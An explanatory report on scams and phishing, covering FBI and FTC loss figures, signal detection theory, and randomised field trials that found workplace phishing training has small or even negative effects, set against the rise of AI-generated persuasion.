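# Can training people to spot scams keep pace with AI-generated persuasion?

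## How scams work and what spotting one requires

A scam is a deception that leads someone to hand over money, information or access to an account. The best-known kind is phishing, in which a message impersonates a trusted party, such as a bank or an employer, to obtain a click, a password, data or money. In spear phishing, the sender uses facts about one recipient to tailor the message to that person. Specialists use the word "lure" for the story in the message, such as a changed holiday policy or a shared document. These messages often arrive by email, text, phone call or social media.

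One standard response to scams is to teach people to spot them. Employers train their staff and send them harmless fake phishing messages, while governments and banks run campaigns for everyone else. These efforts assume that people who know the signs will tell scams from genuine messages often enough to matter. Field trials in workplaces have found that training has only a small effect, and language models and voice cloning have meanwhile made fluent, personal deception easier to produce. How much we can expect of the person reading a message depends on what spotting a scam involves and on how many other obstacles a scammer must get past to reach the money.

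### From the message to the loss

In August 2025, people about to close on a home received an email impersonating their attorneys and had their bank wire more than $449,000 to a fraudster's account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes the case. The case can be divided into five stages: delivery, reading, belief, action and loss.

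Before anyone could read the email, it had to pass filters and checks on whether a message really comes from the address it displays, which run automatically and don't need anyone's attention. If the criminals imitated the law firm's address, a filter could have caught the email. If they had broken into a real mailbox, one of the routes the FBI lists for this type of fraud, the email came from the right address and would have passed a check on the sender. Many scams never pass through an email filter. Nearly 30% of people who reported losing money to a scam in 2025 told the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, that it had started on social media (FTC, 2026).

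Warnings, such as a banner marking a message from outside the organisation, take effect when someone reads the message, as does anything the reader remembers from a course. People have little reason to slow down over a message they are expecting, and the buyers were expecting to hear from their attorneys, probably about money.

Most training targets the belief stage, when the reader decides who is writing and whether the request makes sense. *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020) cites earlier experiments by Rajivan and colleagues, in which phishing emails succeeded more often when they posed as notifications, took an authoritative tone or expressed a shared interest. A payment instruction that appears to come from the reader's own lawyer already carries authority. Provenance, meaning verifiable information about who sent or made something, also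 helps at this stage, because the reader can check a fact instead of relying on an impression. So does calling the attorneys on a number the buyers already had.

The victim then clicks a link, types a password into a form, or transfers money. Defences at this stage can work even when the victim is completely fooled. A phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, does not reveal its secret to a fake site. That would not have helped the home buyers, because the scammers did not need their passwords. A bank might have helped by comparing the payee's name with the name on the account, or by holding a large first payment for a day.

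The buyers told their bank, and their attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank without success. After the buyers filed a complaint with IC3, its Recovery Asset Team asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, which still held the whole sum. In 2025 the team started this process 3,900 times, covering $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million, or 58%. A freeze can also protect other people. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from an older house buyer in Missouri. In April a city office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and because of the earlier freeze the banks questioned the transfer and recalled it. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom the criminals had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

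The 58% covers only the cases in which the team stepped in. The frozen money was about 3% of all the losses people reported to IC3 that year. For the rest, liability rules determine whether the customer or a bank bears the loss.

*SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, describes people as the last line of defence once an email has reached the inbox. That is true within the inbox, but a bank and an FBI team saved the $449,000 after every human reader had failed to spot the scam.

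### What the criminal wants from the victim

The house purchase is one pattern among several, and the differences matter because a lesson that suits one scam can be useless against another.

In credential phishing, the criminal wants a login. The victim types a password into a copy of a familiar sign-in page, and the damage comes later, when someone else uses the account. People decide within seconds whether to trust the page, and spotting a fake usually depends on noticing a small cue such as the web address. They are bad at this when the copy is good. In one older experiment, a well-made fake website fooled 90% of participants.

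In business payment fraud, which the FBI calls business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier, chief executive or lawyer and gets someone with the authority to pay to send money to a new account. The message may have no link or attachment to check. Bank transfers made up about 86% of the payments that complainants reported.

An authorised payment scam tricks the victim into making the payment themselves, and with consumers it can last for months. According to the FBI, a cryptocurrency investment scam usually begins with contact through a text, an advert, a social media site or a dating app, and soon moves to a private messaging platform. The victim joins a group of supposed insiders, pays into a fake trading site and watches fake profits grow. The scammers offer loans so that the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw, they demand taxes and fees, and after they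 vanish others may offer to recover the money for a fee. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of such scams. Of these, 78% did not know they were being scammed, and one was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. Victims believe the scam more because of a relationship and months of apparent evidence than because of any single message.

These categories overlap. The home buyers' case was an authorised payment scam because they were private individuals who made the payment themselves, but the FBI files it under business email compromise.

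### What the loss figures count and what they leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints for 2025. Losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that, and most of the rest came from other crimes such as data breaches. The figures for the main kinds of scam are below. Each average is total losses divided by the number of complaints, including complaints with no loss.

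| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
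| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |

Phishing accounts for 19% of complaints and 1% of losses, but the loss figure may understate the harm it causes. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so when a scammer uses a stolen password to send a false invoice from someone's mailbox, the loss can be recorded under business email compromise instead of phishing. Still, the largest losses in the table came from investments that victims chose to make, which suggests that scam training should cover more than suspicious links.

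*The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC official's testimony to Congress in March, counts 3 million consumer fraud reports for 2025 and $15.9 billion in reported losses, about half of it from investment scams. Imposter scams were the most common, with over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses, nearly three times the 2020 level (FTC, 2026). Scammers most often made contact by text message, but scams that began on social media had the largest total losses. The FTC's total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes reports from IC3.

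Both totals include only reported losses, and most victims don't report. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Estimates of the true cost therefore depend almost entirely on assumptions about unreported losses. The best-known recent figure comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). According to TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026), the federation multiplied the FBI total by 7.1 because a 2017 government survey found that about 14% of financial fraud victims contacted federal authorities. This assumes that victims who don't report lost as much on average as those who do. If people with small losses are less likely to report, the estimate is too high, though shame that kept people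 from reporting very large losses would have the opposite effect.

People over 60 reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The agency explains that under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

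For 2025, the FBI also flagged complaints that mention artificial intelligence. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. Total losses from investment scams were more than $8 billion, and the FBI interprets the gap as a sign that many victims do not notice the AI. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if most investment scams did not use AI. The count cannot distinguish between these explanations because it includes only cases where the victim noticed AI and mentioned it.

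Another gap, more important for training, is that the complaints don't count the scams people recognised and ignored, or the genuine messages they threw away. They record only scams that worked and some attempts that people reported. Losses can rise because people got worse at spotting scams, because scams got better, or because there were more of them. Researchers have to test people to judge how well they detect scams.

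### How people are taught

The annual course is the oldest training format and the most common in offices. Employees go through slides or videos on the signs of a fake message and take a quiz, and the employer records that they finished. The employer schedules the course at its own convenience, and the next real scam may be months away.

In simulated phishing, an organisation sends harmless fake phishing messages to its own staff and records who clicks. In embedded training, only those who click see teaching material, which appears immediately on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake. Organisations usually measure results by the click rate, the share of recipients who click, which they may calculate from messages sent or messages delivered.

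In training games, players sort messages or web addresses into genuine and fake and get immediate feedback. Designers have to include genuine items, or players could win by rejecting everything.

Public campaigns reach people who have no employer to train them. They have to be short, so they mostly broadcast a rule or a warning about a current scam. The FBI issues public service announcements throughout the year, and one in September 2025 offered an infographic on deepfake scams, made with the American Bankers Association Foundation. Workplaces have been slower to teach people about AI. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in October that almost two thirds of UK workers had received no training in spotting AI-driven threats, and that those who had been trained learned about them as part of a generic course.

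### Telling scams apart, and merely being suspicious

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s for problems such as reading a radar screen, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. A person who trusts nothing can avoid every scam, but they haven't learned to tell scams from genuine messages, and they will be hard to work with.

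Suppose each message produces some degree of suspicion in the reader. Scams produce more on average, but the two groups overlap: some genuine messages look odd and some scams look ordinary. The reader sets a threshold and treats everything above it as a scam. A scam above the threshold is a hit. A genuine message above it is a false alarm. The proportions of each give two numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

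c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Discrimination, d′, is the difference in suspicion between the average scam and the average genuine message, in standard deviations. A reader with a d′ of zero is guessing. The response criterion, c, is the reader's threshold for calling a message a scam, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means the reader readily calls messages scams. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, which is only roughly true of real mail.

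The figures in the next table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Illustrative reader | Scams caught (hits) | Genuine messages rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| More cautious, no more skilled | 90% | 34% | 1.68 | −0.44 |
| Harder scams, still catching 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Harder scams, threshold still neutral | 66% | 34% | 0.84 | 0 |

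At the starting point d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. Suppose a course frightens this reader without teaching anything. The threshold drops and hits rise to 90%, so the course looks successful if only hits are measured. Because d′ stays at 1.68, false alarms must also rise, to about 34%, and the reader now ignores a third of the genuine mail or sends it to the security team.

A simulated phishing test would miss this completely. Treat each click on a fake as a missed scam, and the click rate falls from 20% to 10% of delivered messages. It would fall by exactly as much if the course had taught real skill and false alarms had stayed at 20%, in which case d′ would have gone up to 2.12. The fakes alone cannot distinguish the two outcomes. To do that a researcher must also count how people treat genuine messages, as the high school study's method requires. (Even the first half is generous, because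 some people who did not click never opened the email.)

The lower half of the table shows what happens if scams become more like genuine messages. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists realistic content and personal targeting among the effects of AI on phishing, and either would make scams harder to distinguish from genuine messages. If d′ halves to 0.84, a reader who still wants to catch 80% of scams must reject half of all genuine messages. A reader who keeps a neutral threshold misses a third of the scams and rejects a third of the genuine messages. More caution can reduce the number of missed scams, but only by rejecting more genuine messages. Reducing both errors requires better discrimination or better evidence in the message itself.

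### The problem of rarity

The calculations so far leave out how rare scams are. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that 1 message in 1,000 is a scam, and that a reader catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 5% of genuine messages. This reader has a d′ of about 2.9, far better than any in the table. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are scams, and the reader flags 90 of them. The reader also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine messages, so under 2% of the 5,085 flagged messages are scams.

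For half the alarms to be right while still catching 90% of scams, a person would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% and a d′ of roughly 4.4. Ordinary caution can't achieve this because it raises false alarms. A colleague who trusts every message is right 99.9% of the time and gets more work done, so everyday experience with email rewards trust until a scam arrives.

The illustrative reader raises about 55 false alarms for every scam caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. Few employers would accept that many ignored clients, but that many short phone calls would be worth making to prevent a $449,000 loss. The home buyers had only a handful of payment instructions to check. They could have called the attorneys before any transfer, using a number from an earlier letter, without needing any skill at spotting fakes. Checking the rest of their email this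 way would be impractical.

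## What field trials of workplace phishing training found

Staff can't phone the sender of every email, so most employers try to make them better at judging messages. Many then send simulated phishing emails every month and track the click rate. When it falls, the training appears to have worked.

But a click rate depends on the message as well as the reader, and the messages change from month to month. A fair test therefore compares trained staff with untrained colleagues who receive the same emails. Large trials of this kind have found much smaller effects than the falling click rates suggest, and at one company the staff who were shown a lesson did worse.

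### Why a falling click rate proves little

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, which sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing message in each of eight months in 2023. The hospital used ten different emails. A notice about a suspended Outlook account drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a message about a change to the holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Click rates could differ even between emails on similar subjects. An email about enrolling for staff benefits, which also concerned employment terms, drew clicks from 7.6%.

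Among the hospital's untrained staff, 31.0% clicked on the holiday message and 3.4% clicked on a warning about a login problem. If the hospital had trained nobody and sent the holiday message in January and the login warning in June, its click rate would have fallen by almost 90% without anyone learning anything. In the opposite order, the rate would have risen about ninefold, and the same people would have appeared to get worse at spotting scams.

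Comparing one organisation's click rate with another's has the same weakness. Sommestad and Karlzén's *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* found that, across 48 papers on field experiments, an average of 21% of people fell for the messages. An employer with a lower click rate may have careful staff, or may have sent unconvincing emails.

Repeating one lure every month would not help much, because people would remember it and warn each other. An employer could rotate the lures so that each month had the same mix, but other things would still change. Experienced staff leave and new ones arrive, people go on holiday, and a real attack in the news makes people more cautious for a while.

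A control group helps separate the effect of training from the effects of the messages and their timing. The employer splits its staff at random, trains one group, and sends everyone the same messages over the same period. An unconvincing message or a quiet month affects both groups alike, so any difference between them comes from the training or from chance. Larger groups reduce the role of chance, which matters a great deal if the effect is small.

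Few studies meet this standard. Ho and colleagues point out that several workplace studies reported falling click rates without a true control group, and that much of the earlier support for training came from laboratories, where volunteers knew they were there to learn. Security awareness research more broadly has the same problem. In *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025) reviewed 29 papers and found that about 76% of the empirical studies relied on students, simulated environments or convenience samples from single organisations.

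### How trained staff compared with untrained colleagues

UC San Diego Health randomly divided its employees into five groups of about 3,950, which stayed the same for the whole trial. Employees in the control group who clicked a simulated phishing link saw an ordinary "page not found" error. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw embedded training based on material from the security company Proofpoint. One group got a page of general tips, and another got an interactive exercise with questions. The remaining two got versions of the tips or the exercise tailored to the email that had just fooled them.

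The table shows the share of all recipients who clicked on each lure. The figures for trained staff are averages across the four training groups.

| Lure | Untrained staff | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday policy change | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Dress code change | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Docusign document | 11.1% | 10.0% |
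| OneDrive document | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Other shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Across the ten lures, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in groups this large. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%. No training format was consistently best. The most persuasive lure worked almost equally well on trained and untrained staff, and the choice of lure affected clicking far more than training did.

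Because the hospital sent only fakes, its figures can't separate better discrimination from greater caution. The other large workplace trials have the same gap.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit from training at an American financial technology company. Unlike the hospital's training, this training was compulsory and came before the test. Of the 12,511 employees in the analysis, about half watched lecture videos and took a quiz. Nearly all the rest did the same and then practised on sample phishing emails. A control group was trained after the trial. Each person received one simulated phishing message within three months.

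Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. Trained employees reported the message slightly more often (9.7% against 8.9%), but neither difference was statistically significant. Adding the practice exercises made no significant difference either.

The trial's weak point is its control group, which had only 462 people because the company had to train most of its staff to meet compliance rules. About 45 people in that group clicked. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published rates, runs from 2.1 percentage points fewer clicks among trained staff to 3.5 points more, a range that includes the hospital's improvement of 1.7 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none, so the paper's title overstates the result.

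Rozema and Davis also tested whether the difficulty of the lure mattered. Members of the company's security staff rated the emails using the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that combines the number of suspicious cues in a message with how well its story fits the recipient's work. Easy lures drew clicks from 7.0% of recipients, medium ones from 8.7% and hard ones from 15.0%. This confirms that an employer can lower its click rate by choosing easier tests. The difficulty labels are puzzling, though, because the easy emails contained 13 to 17 cues and the hard ones 14 to 18, and two of the hard ones had stories that fitted the workplace poorly.

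The one hint in training's favour was that the comparison between trained and untrained staff shifted by more than nine points towards training when the lure was hard, relative to easier messages. But if the company spread its emails evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard lure. The hospital trial had far more untrained staff, and it found that training gave almost no benefit against its most persuasive message.

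### The company where training backfired

The most worrying result comes from Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021). *Phishing in Organizations* followed 14,733 employees of a large company, whose business includes logistics, transport and finance, for 15 months from July 2019. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake site or enabling macros in an attached file. The page explained what they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it.

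Employees assigned to the training page clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 3,087 clicks and 2,155 dangerous actions among the other employees. Each half received roughly 59,000 emails, so the click rates were about 6.1% with training and 5.2% without. Easier lures can't explain the gap, because both halves received the same eight emails and the company randomised their order.

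These totals include first mistakes, which people made before they had seen the page. The number of people who clicked on two or more emails is more informative, and it was 801 in the training half and 647 in the other. Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and feeling safe doesn't prove that they were careless.

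The training being voluntary is not enough to explain the result, because the San Diego employees could also close their training pages, and on average they did slightly better than their untrained colleagues. Ho and colleagues report that a smaller trial by Lain's group, published in 2024, found a small improvement from embedded training, but that emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. So this kind of training can do harm, but it does not seem to do so in general.

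Earlier evidence had pointed the same way. In 2014, Caputo and colleagues published a randomised trial of embedded training with 1,359 employees and three rounds of simulated phishing. They found no significant difference between employees who saw a training page and those who did not.

### What staff did with the lessons

One reason to expect little from embedded training is that most people hardly look at it. More than half of the training sessions in San Diego ended within ten seconds. Staff closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the format, although some of these may have been recorded as lasting zero seconds because the browser blocked scripts. Staff reached the end and pressed the completion button in only 24% of sessions. In one of the older laboratory studies, by contrast, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training.

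Ho and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people don't treat security as a priority when they are trying to get something else done. Tiredness with repeated tests doesn't seem to be the cause, since employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

Most employees also never see the lesson, because it appears only after a click, and in the median exercise 10% of recipients clicked. Avoiding one fake message did not reliably predict avoiding the next. Hundreds of employees avoided seven messages and then clicked on the eighth.

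The most encouraging finding is that people who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing message than people who were shown the same kind of exercise but didn't complete one. The paper sometimes describes this as a 19% lower likelihood, which is slightly different, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For someone with a 12% chance of clicking, 19% lower odds means a chance of about 9.9%, a reduction of roughly 17%. The proportional reduction would be even smaller for a very persuasive lure.

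The result may also reflect selection, because employees chose whether to finish the exercise, and those conscientious enough to do so may be careful with email anyway. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also offer a reason to think the exercise may have taught something. People who completed a page of static tips did no better than those who left it unfinished. If conscientiousness alone explained the result, those who finished the static page should have done better too.

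That argument helps but isn't conclusive, because the interactive version was harder to finish. Employees had to answer every question, whereas on the static page they had to scroll to the bottom and press a button. The people who finished the harder task may therefore have been more careful to begin with. To find out, an employer would have to require a randomly chosen group to complete the exercise, then compare everyone in that group, including those who resisted, with people who weren't required to complete it.

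Getting people to do more training looks less promising. Overall, spending more time on the training pages was not associated with fewer clicks. Each extra static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of a later click, but only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several lessons, so the higher odds may reflect their susceptibility more than any effect of the lessons.

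### The annual course

UC San Diego Health also required everyone to take a yearly online course from KnowBe4, another security training company, that covered phishing and included quizzes. Employees had joined at different times of year, so in any month some had just finished the course and others had taken it nearly a year earlier. If the course taught people something that gradually faded, the recent finishers should have clicked less.

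Employees who had finished the course within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue for it. The odds of clicking fell very slightly with each additional 30 days since the course, whereas a fading benefit would have made them rise, but the change was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than the trial of embedded training because the hospital had no group that had never taken the course. A course with a permanent benefit would produce the same flat line as a useless one. Permanent benefit seems unlikely, since earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes faded within months, but the data can't rule it out. Back and Guerette's earlier study of 2,000 university employees found that those who had completed awareness training clicked more often than those who hadn't. But its groups were not truly random, and up to six months may have passed between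 the course and the test.

### The evidence in training's favour

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the strongest success. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European subsidiaries of one holding company throughout 2024. Each employee could receive up to ten simulated phishing messages, drawn from 31 templates. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded a file or submitted information had to complete a short training module before going back to work. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5% of messages in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

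The study measured behaviour over a full year, and the training was harder to ignore than a page that staff could close, so the improvement may well be partly real. But the study had no untrained group, and some lures worked far better than others. One fake notification from a project management tool succeeded 36% of the time, while two other templates fooled nobody. The monthly figures are raw percentages, so weaker lures later in the year could have produced some of the fall.

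Staff absences and recruitment also affected the rate. It was lowest, at 2.8%, in August, when many staff were away and not reading their email. During hiring periods, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the unsafe actions, even though they had all just passed a security test with at least eight correct answers out of ten. Months of simulated phishing may have helped the established staff, or newcomers may not yet have known what a normal message from the company looked like.

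Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, and conclude that the training made people 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. The conclusion doesn't follow, because some of those people would have avoided a second mistake without the training. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of employees who clicked once never clicked again, even though half of the participants had no training page.

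Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes a 2019 study at an American healthcare organisation in which employees who had clicked on at least five simulated phishing messages had to take a course. They remained more likely to click than their colleagues. The study offers little evidence about people who rarely click, but it does not support the idea that training would work if it were compulsory.

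Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Jensen and colleagues in 2017, which *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises. It involved 355 university students and staff. Some learned rules for spotting phishing, others had mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about what a message asks for, and a control group had no training. Ten days later, a simulated message asked for their university login details. In the mindfulness group 7.5% responded, compared with 13.4% of those who learned rules. The mindfulness group also did better than the control group.

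The experiment had a control group and a realistic test, but it was small. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the difference between the two kinds of training would be fewer than ten people. It also measured how well people remembered the lesson over only ten days, while employers hope training will last for months.

Training has produced larger effects against scams that don't arrive by email. The University of Twente's *PhD defence Jan Willem Bullee* (2017) summarises experiments in which researchers posed as offenders and recorded whether people complied. On the phone, 40% of people complied without a prior briefing, compared with 17.2% with one. Face to face, the figures were 59% and 37%. These reductions are substantial, but the experiments didn't test how employees would handle a fake document notification among dozens of genuine ones.

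### Why reviews look more positive than the large trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which can reveal effects that individual studies are too small to detect. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found a clear overall benefit. The effect size was a Cohen's d of 0.75, which researchers would normally regard as fairly large. Cohen's d is the difference between averages in standard deviations, and is not the same as the d′ of signal detection.

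Most of that benefit was in what people knew or believed. The effect was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, but 0.36 for behaviour (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80). According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, the behavioural figure comes from studies that compared separate groups of people, and 48 of the 69 studies measured things like knowledge or intentions, while 33 measured behaviour. Some of those 33 used click rates, but others relied on participants' own accounts of their behaviour.

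The meta-analysis by Prümmer and colleagues leaves open whether training works, because its confidence interval includes both zero and large benefits. Their conclusion that the results show "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour" is therefore too strong. With the usual conversion from d to odds, a d of 0.36 would reduce a click rate of 13.8%, the average for untrained staff in San Diego, to about 7.7%. The effect in the San Diego trial corresponds to a d of less than 0.06. For the ordinary embedded lessons that employers buy, that trial is the better guide because it was randomised and included thousands of staff.

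An earlier meta-analysis, *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullee and Junger, 2020), offers more hope for particular kinds of training. It combined 19 experimental studies with a total of 23,146 participants. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. Training worked better when it was intensive or had a narrow focus. These findings do not prove that intensive courses protect people at work, because an experiment can measure results with a quiz instead of a simulated attack. They do fit the contrast between Bullee's briefings on a specific threat and a web page that most people close within ten seconds.

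### What a small improvement is worth

Whether a drop of 1.7 percentage points matters depends on how many clicks an attacker needs. If an attacker sends a phishing message to ten employees, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. The attacker gets at least one click the other 65% of the time. If training lowers each employee's chance to 8.3%, the attacker still gets at least one click 58% of the time.

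Colleagues' clicks are not fully independent, since one person may warn the others or a whole team may be expecting the same kind of document. A click also doesn't always lead to a stolen password or an infected computer. But the calculation shows why a modest improvement in individual behaviour can leave an organisation almost as exposed as before. With 100 recipients, at least one click is practically certain at either rate.

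The improvement is worth more when each click does separate damage. If every click cost the employer the same amount, a fall in the click rate from 10% to 8.3% would cut losses by 17%. That might justify a cheap lesson, but it would be harder to justify an expensive programme that takes up everyone's time.

Attackers can also keep trying. In the first month of the San Diego trial, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, including staff who received training throughout. For the chance that at least one of ten recipients clicks to be only 10%, the individual click rate would have to be about 1%, but even the least persuasive email in the trial had a rate of 1.8%.

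## Why the lessons change little and how fast they fade

A phishing lesson prevents a click only if an employee receives it, reads it, remembers it and thinks of it when the next phishing message arrives, probably in the middle of other work. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a workforce gets the lesson, a quarter of those people read it, half of the readers remember it when an attack comes, and half of those think of it in time. The lesson would then help about 3% of the staff.

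### Who gets the lesson and who reads it

Embedded training goes only to people who click, so it misses most of the workforce. One remedy is to send the explanation to everyone. University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025) summarises three experiments that tried this with thousands of students. Some students saw feedback as soon as they clicked, while others got a message days later whether or not they had clicked. Explaining the test to everyone helped students recognise later fakes for months, and the explanation did not have to come immediately after the click. The university's announcement gives no click rates, so the benefit may have been small. The training company KnowBe4 donated the software and helped to fund the research.

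Sending everyone a lesson achieves little if they don't read it. *Going spear phishing*, a trial published by Caputo and colleagues in 2014, compared four framings of the same lesson. It could not show whether the framing mattered, because employees didn't read the material. Many people clicked every link or none, whether or not they had received training.

### A warning in place of a lesson

If people improve after a lesson they haven't read, something else must be helping them. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to find out what. They worked with a Swiss company of about 60,000 employees that had run phishing tests for years. Between August and October 2021, the company sent 4,554 randomly chosen employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Each email led to a fake site that asked for the employee's work login, and anyone who submitted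 one failed the test.

The company randomly divided these employees into nine groups of about 500. After a failure, some groups saw the usual training page immediately, some got an email about it the next morning, and some got no training. In certain groups, employees also received a warning the morning after their first failure that a second would mean compulsory training. The warning, which also went to their manager, contained no lesson about phishing.

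The table shows how many of the people who failed once went on to fail again. The percentages combine the published figures for people who failed two tests and people who failed all three.

| What followed a first failure | People who failed at least once | Share who failed again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 31.5% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.9% |
| Warning only | 136 | 15.4% |
| Training page at once, plus warning | 143 | 14.0% |
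| Training the next morning | 146 | 13.7% |

All four interventions worked significantly better than no intervention. The warning alone worked at least as well as the training page. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they submitted logins, and the warning group clicked on fewer links. Adding the training page to the warning did not significantly improve results. Training people the next morning worked as well as training them immediately, so an employer can let them finish what they are doing first.

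Rewards did not help. The company promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, but they reported no more emails than the control group and were just as likely to fall for phishing. One employee said in an interview, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing."

Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder that phishing exists, which both the page and the warning provide. This would also explain how people can improve without reading the lesson. The researchers suggest that their earlier 15-month trial found no benefit because its emails were too far apart for the reminder to last. The spacing could explain the lack of benefit, but not why the staff with the training page did worse.

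The trial did not test a reminder alone, because the warning also carried a threat and the manager knew about the failure. Supervisors enforced the next-morning training too, so all three of the lowest rates in the table come from groups in which a manager was involved. Embarrassment in front of the boss might therefore partly explain the low rates. But 20.0% of people failed again in a group that got both next-morning training and the warning, which doesn't fit that explanation well. With about 140 people in each group, a difference of six percentage points is only eight or nine people. To isolate the reminder, an employer could send one group a plain note saying that the email was a test, with no lesson, threat or copy to the manager.

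The evidence against compulsory training is weaker still. Employees in the warning-only group had to take training after a second failure, and Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit from it. But only about 21 people in that group failed twice or more. Of those, 2 failed all three tests, compared with 10 of about 40 in the control group. These numbers are too small to show that compulsory training doesn't work, and if anything they favour it.

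### Knowing the rules and thinking of them

After the trial, the researchers interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests. Almost all of those who had seen the training page said they hadn't gone through it, either because they had no time or because they closed it once they realised the email was a test. The few who had read it felt they already knew the rules. Several blamed the volume of email. "You just click: Next, next, next," one said. The employees valued the regular reminder most.

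Lain and colleagues argue from this that phishing is more a problem of attention than of knowledge. Their interviews support this view, but only about one in eight of the people they invited took part, and someone explaining a mistake at work may find it easier to say they were busy than to say they didn't know what to look for.

Inattention is only part of the reason people miss phishing emails, as a quiz at a German state surveying office shows. Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, showed employees 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. The employees knew they were looking for phishing, and the screenshots displayed the address behind any dangerous link. Yet those who had not yet been trained caught only 62% of the fakes. A different group, tested straight after a tutorial, caught 80%. So the tutorial taught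 people something they hadn't known, but they still missed one fake in five even when spotting them was their only task.

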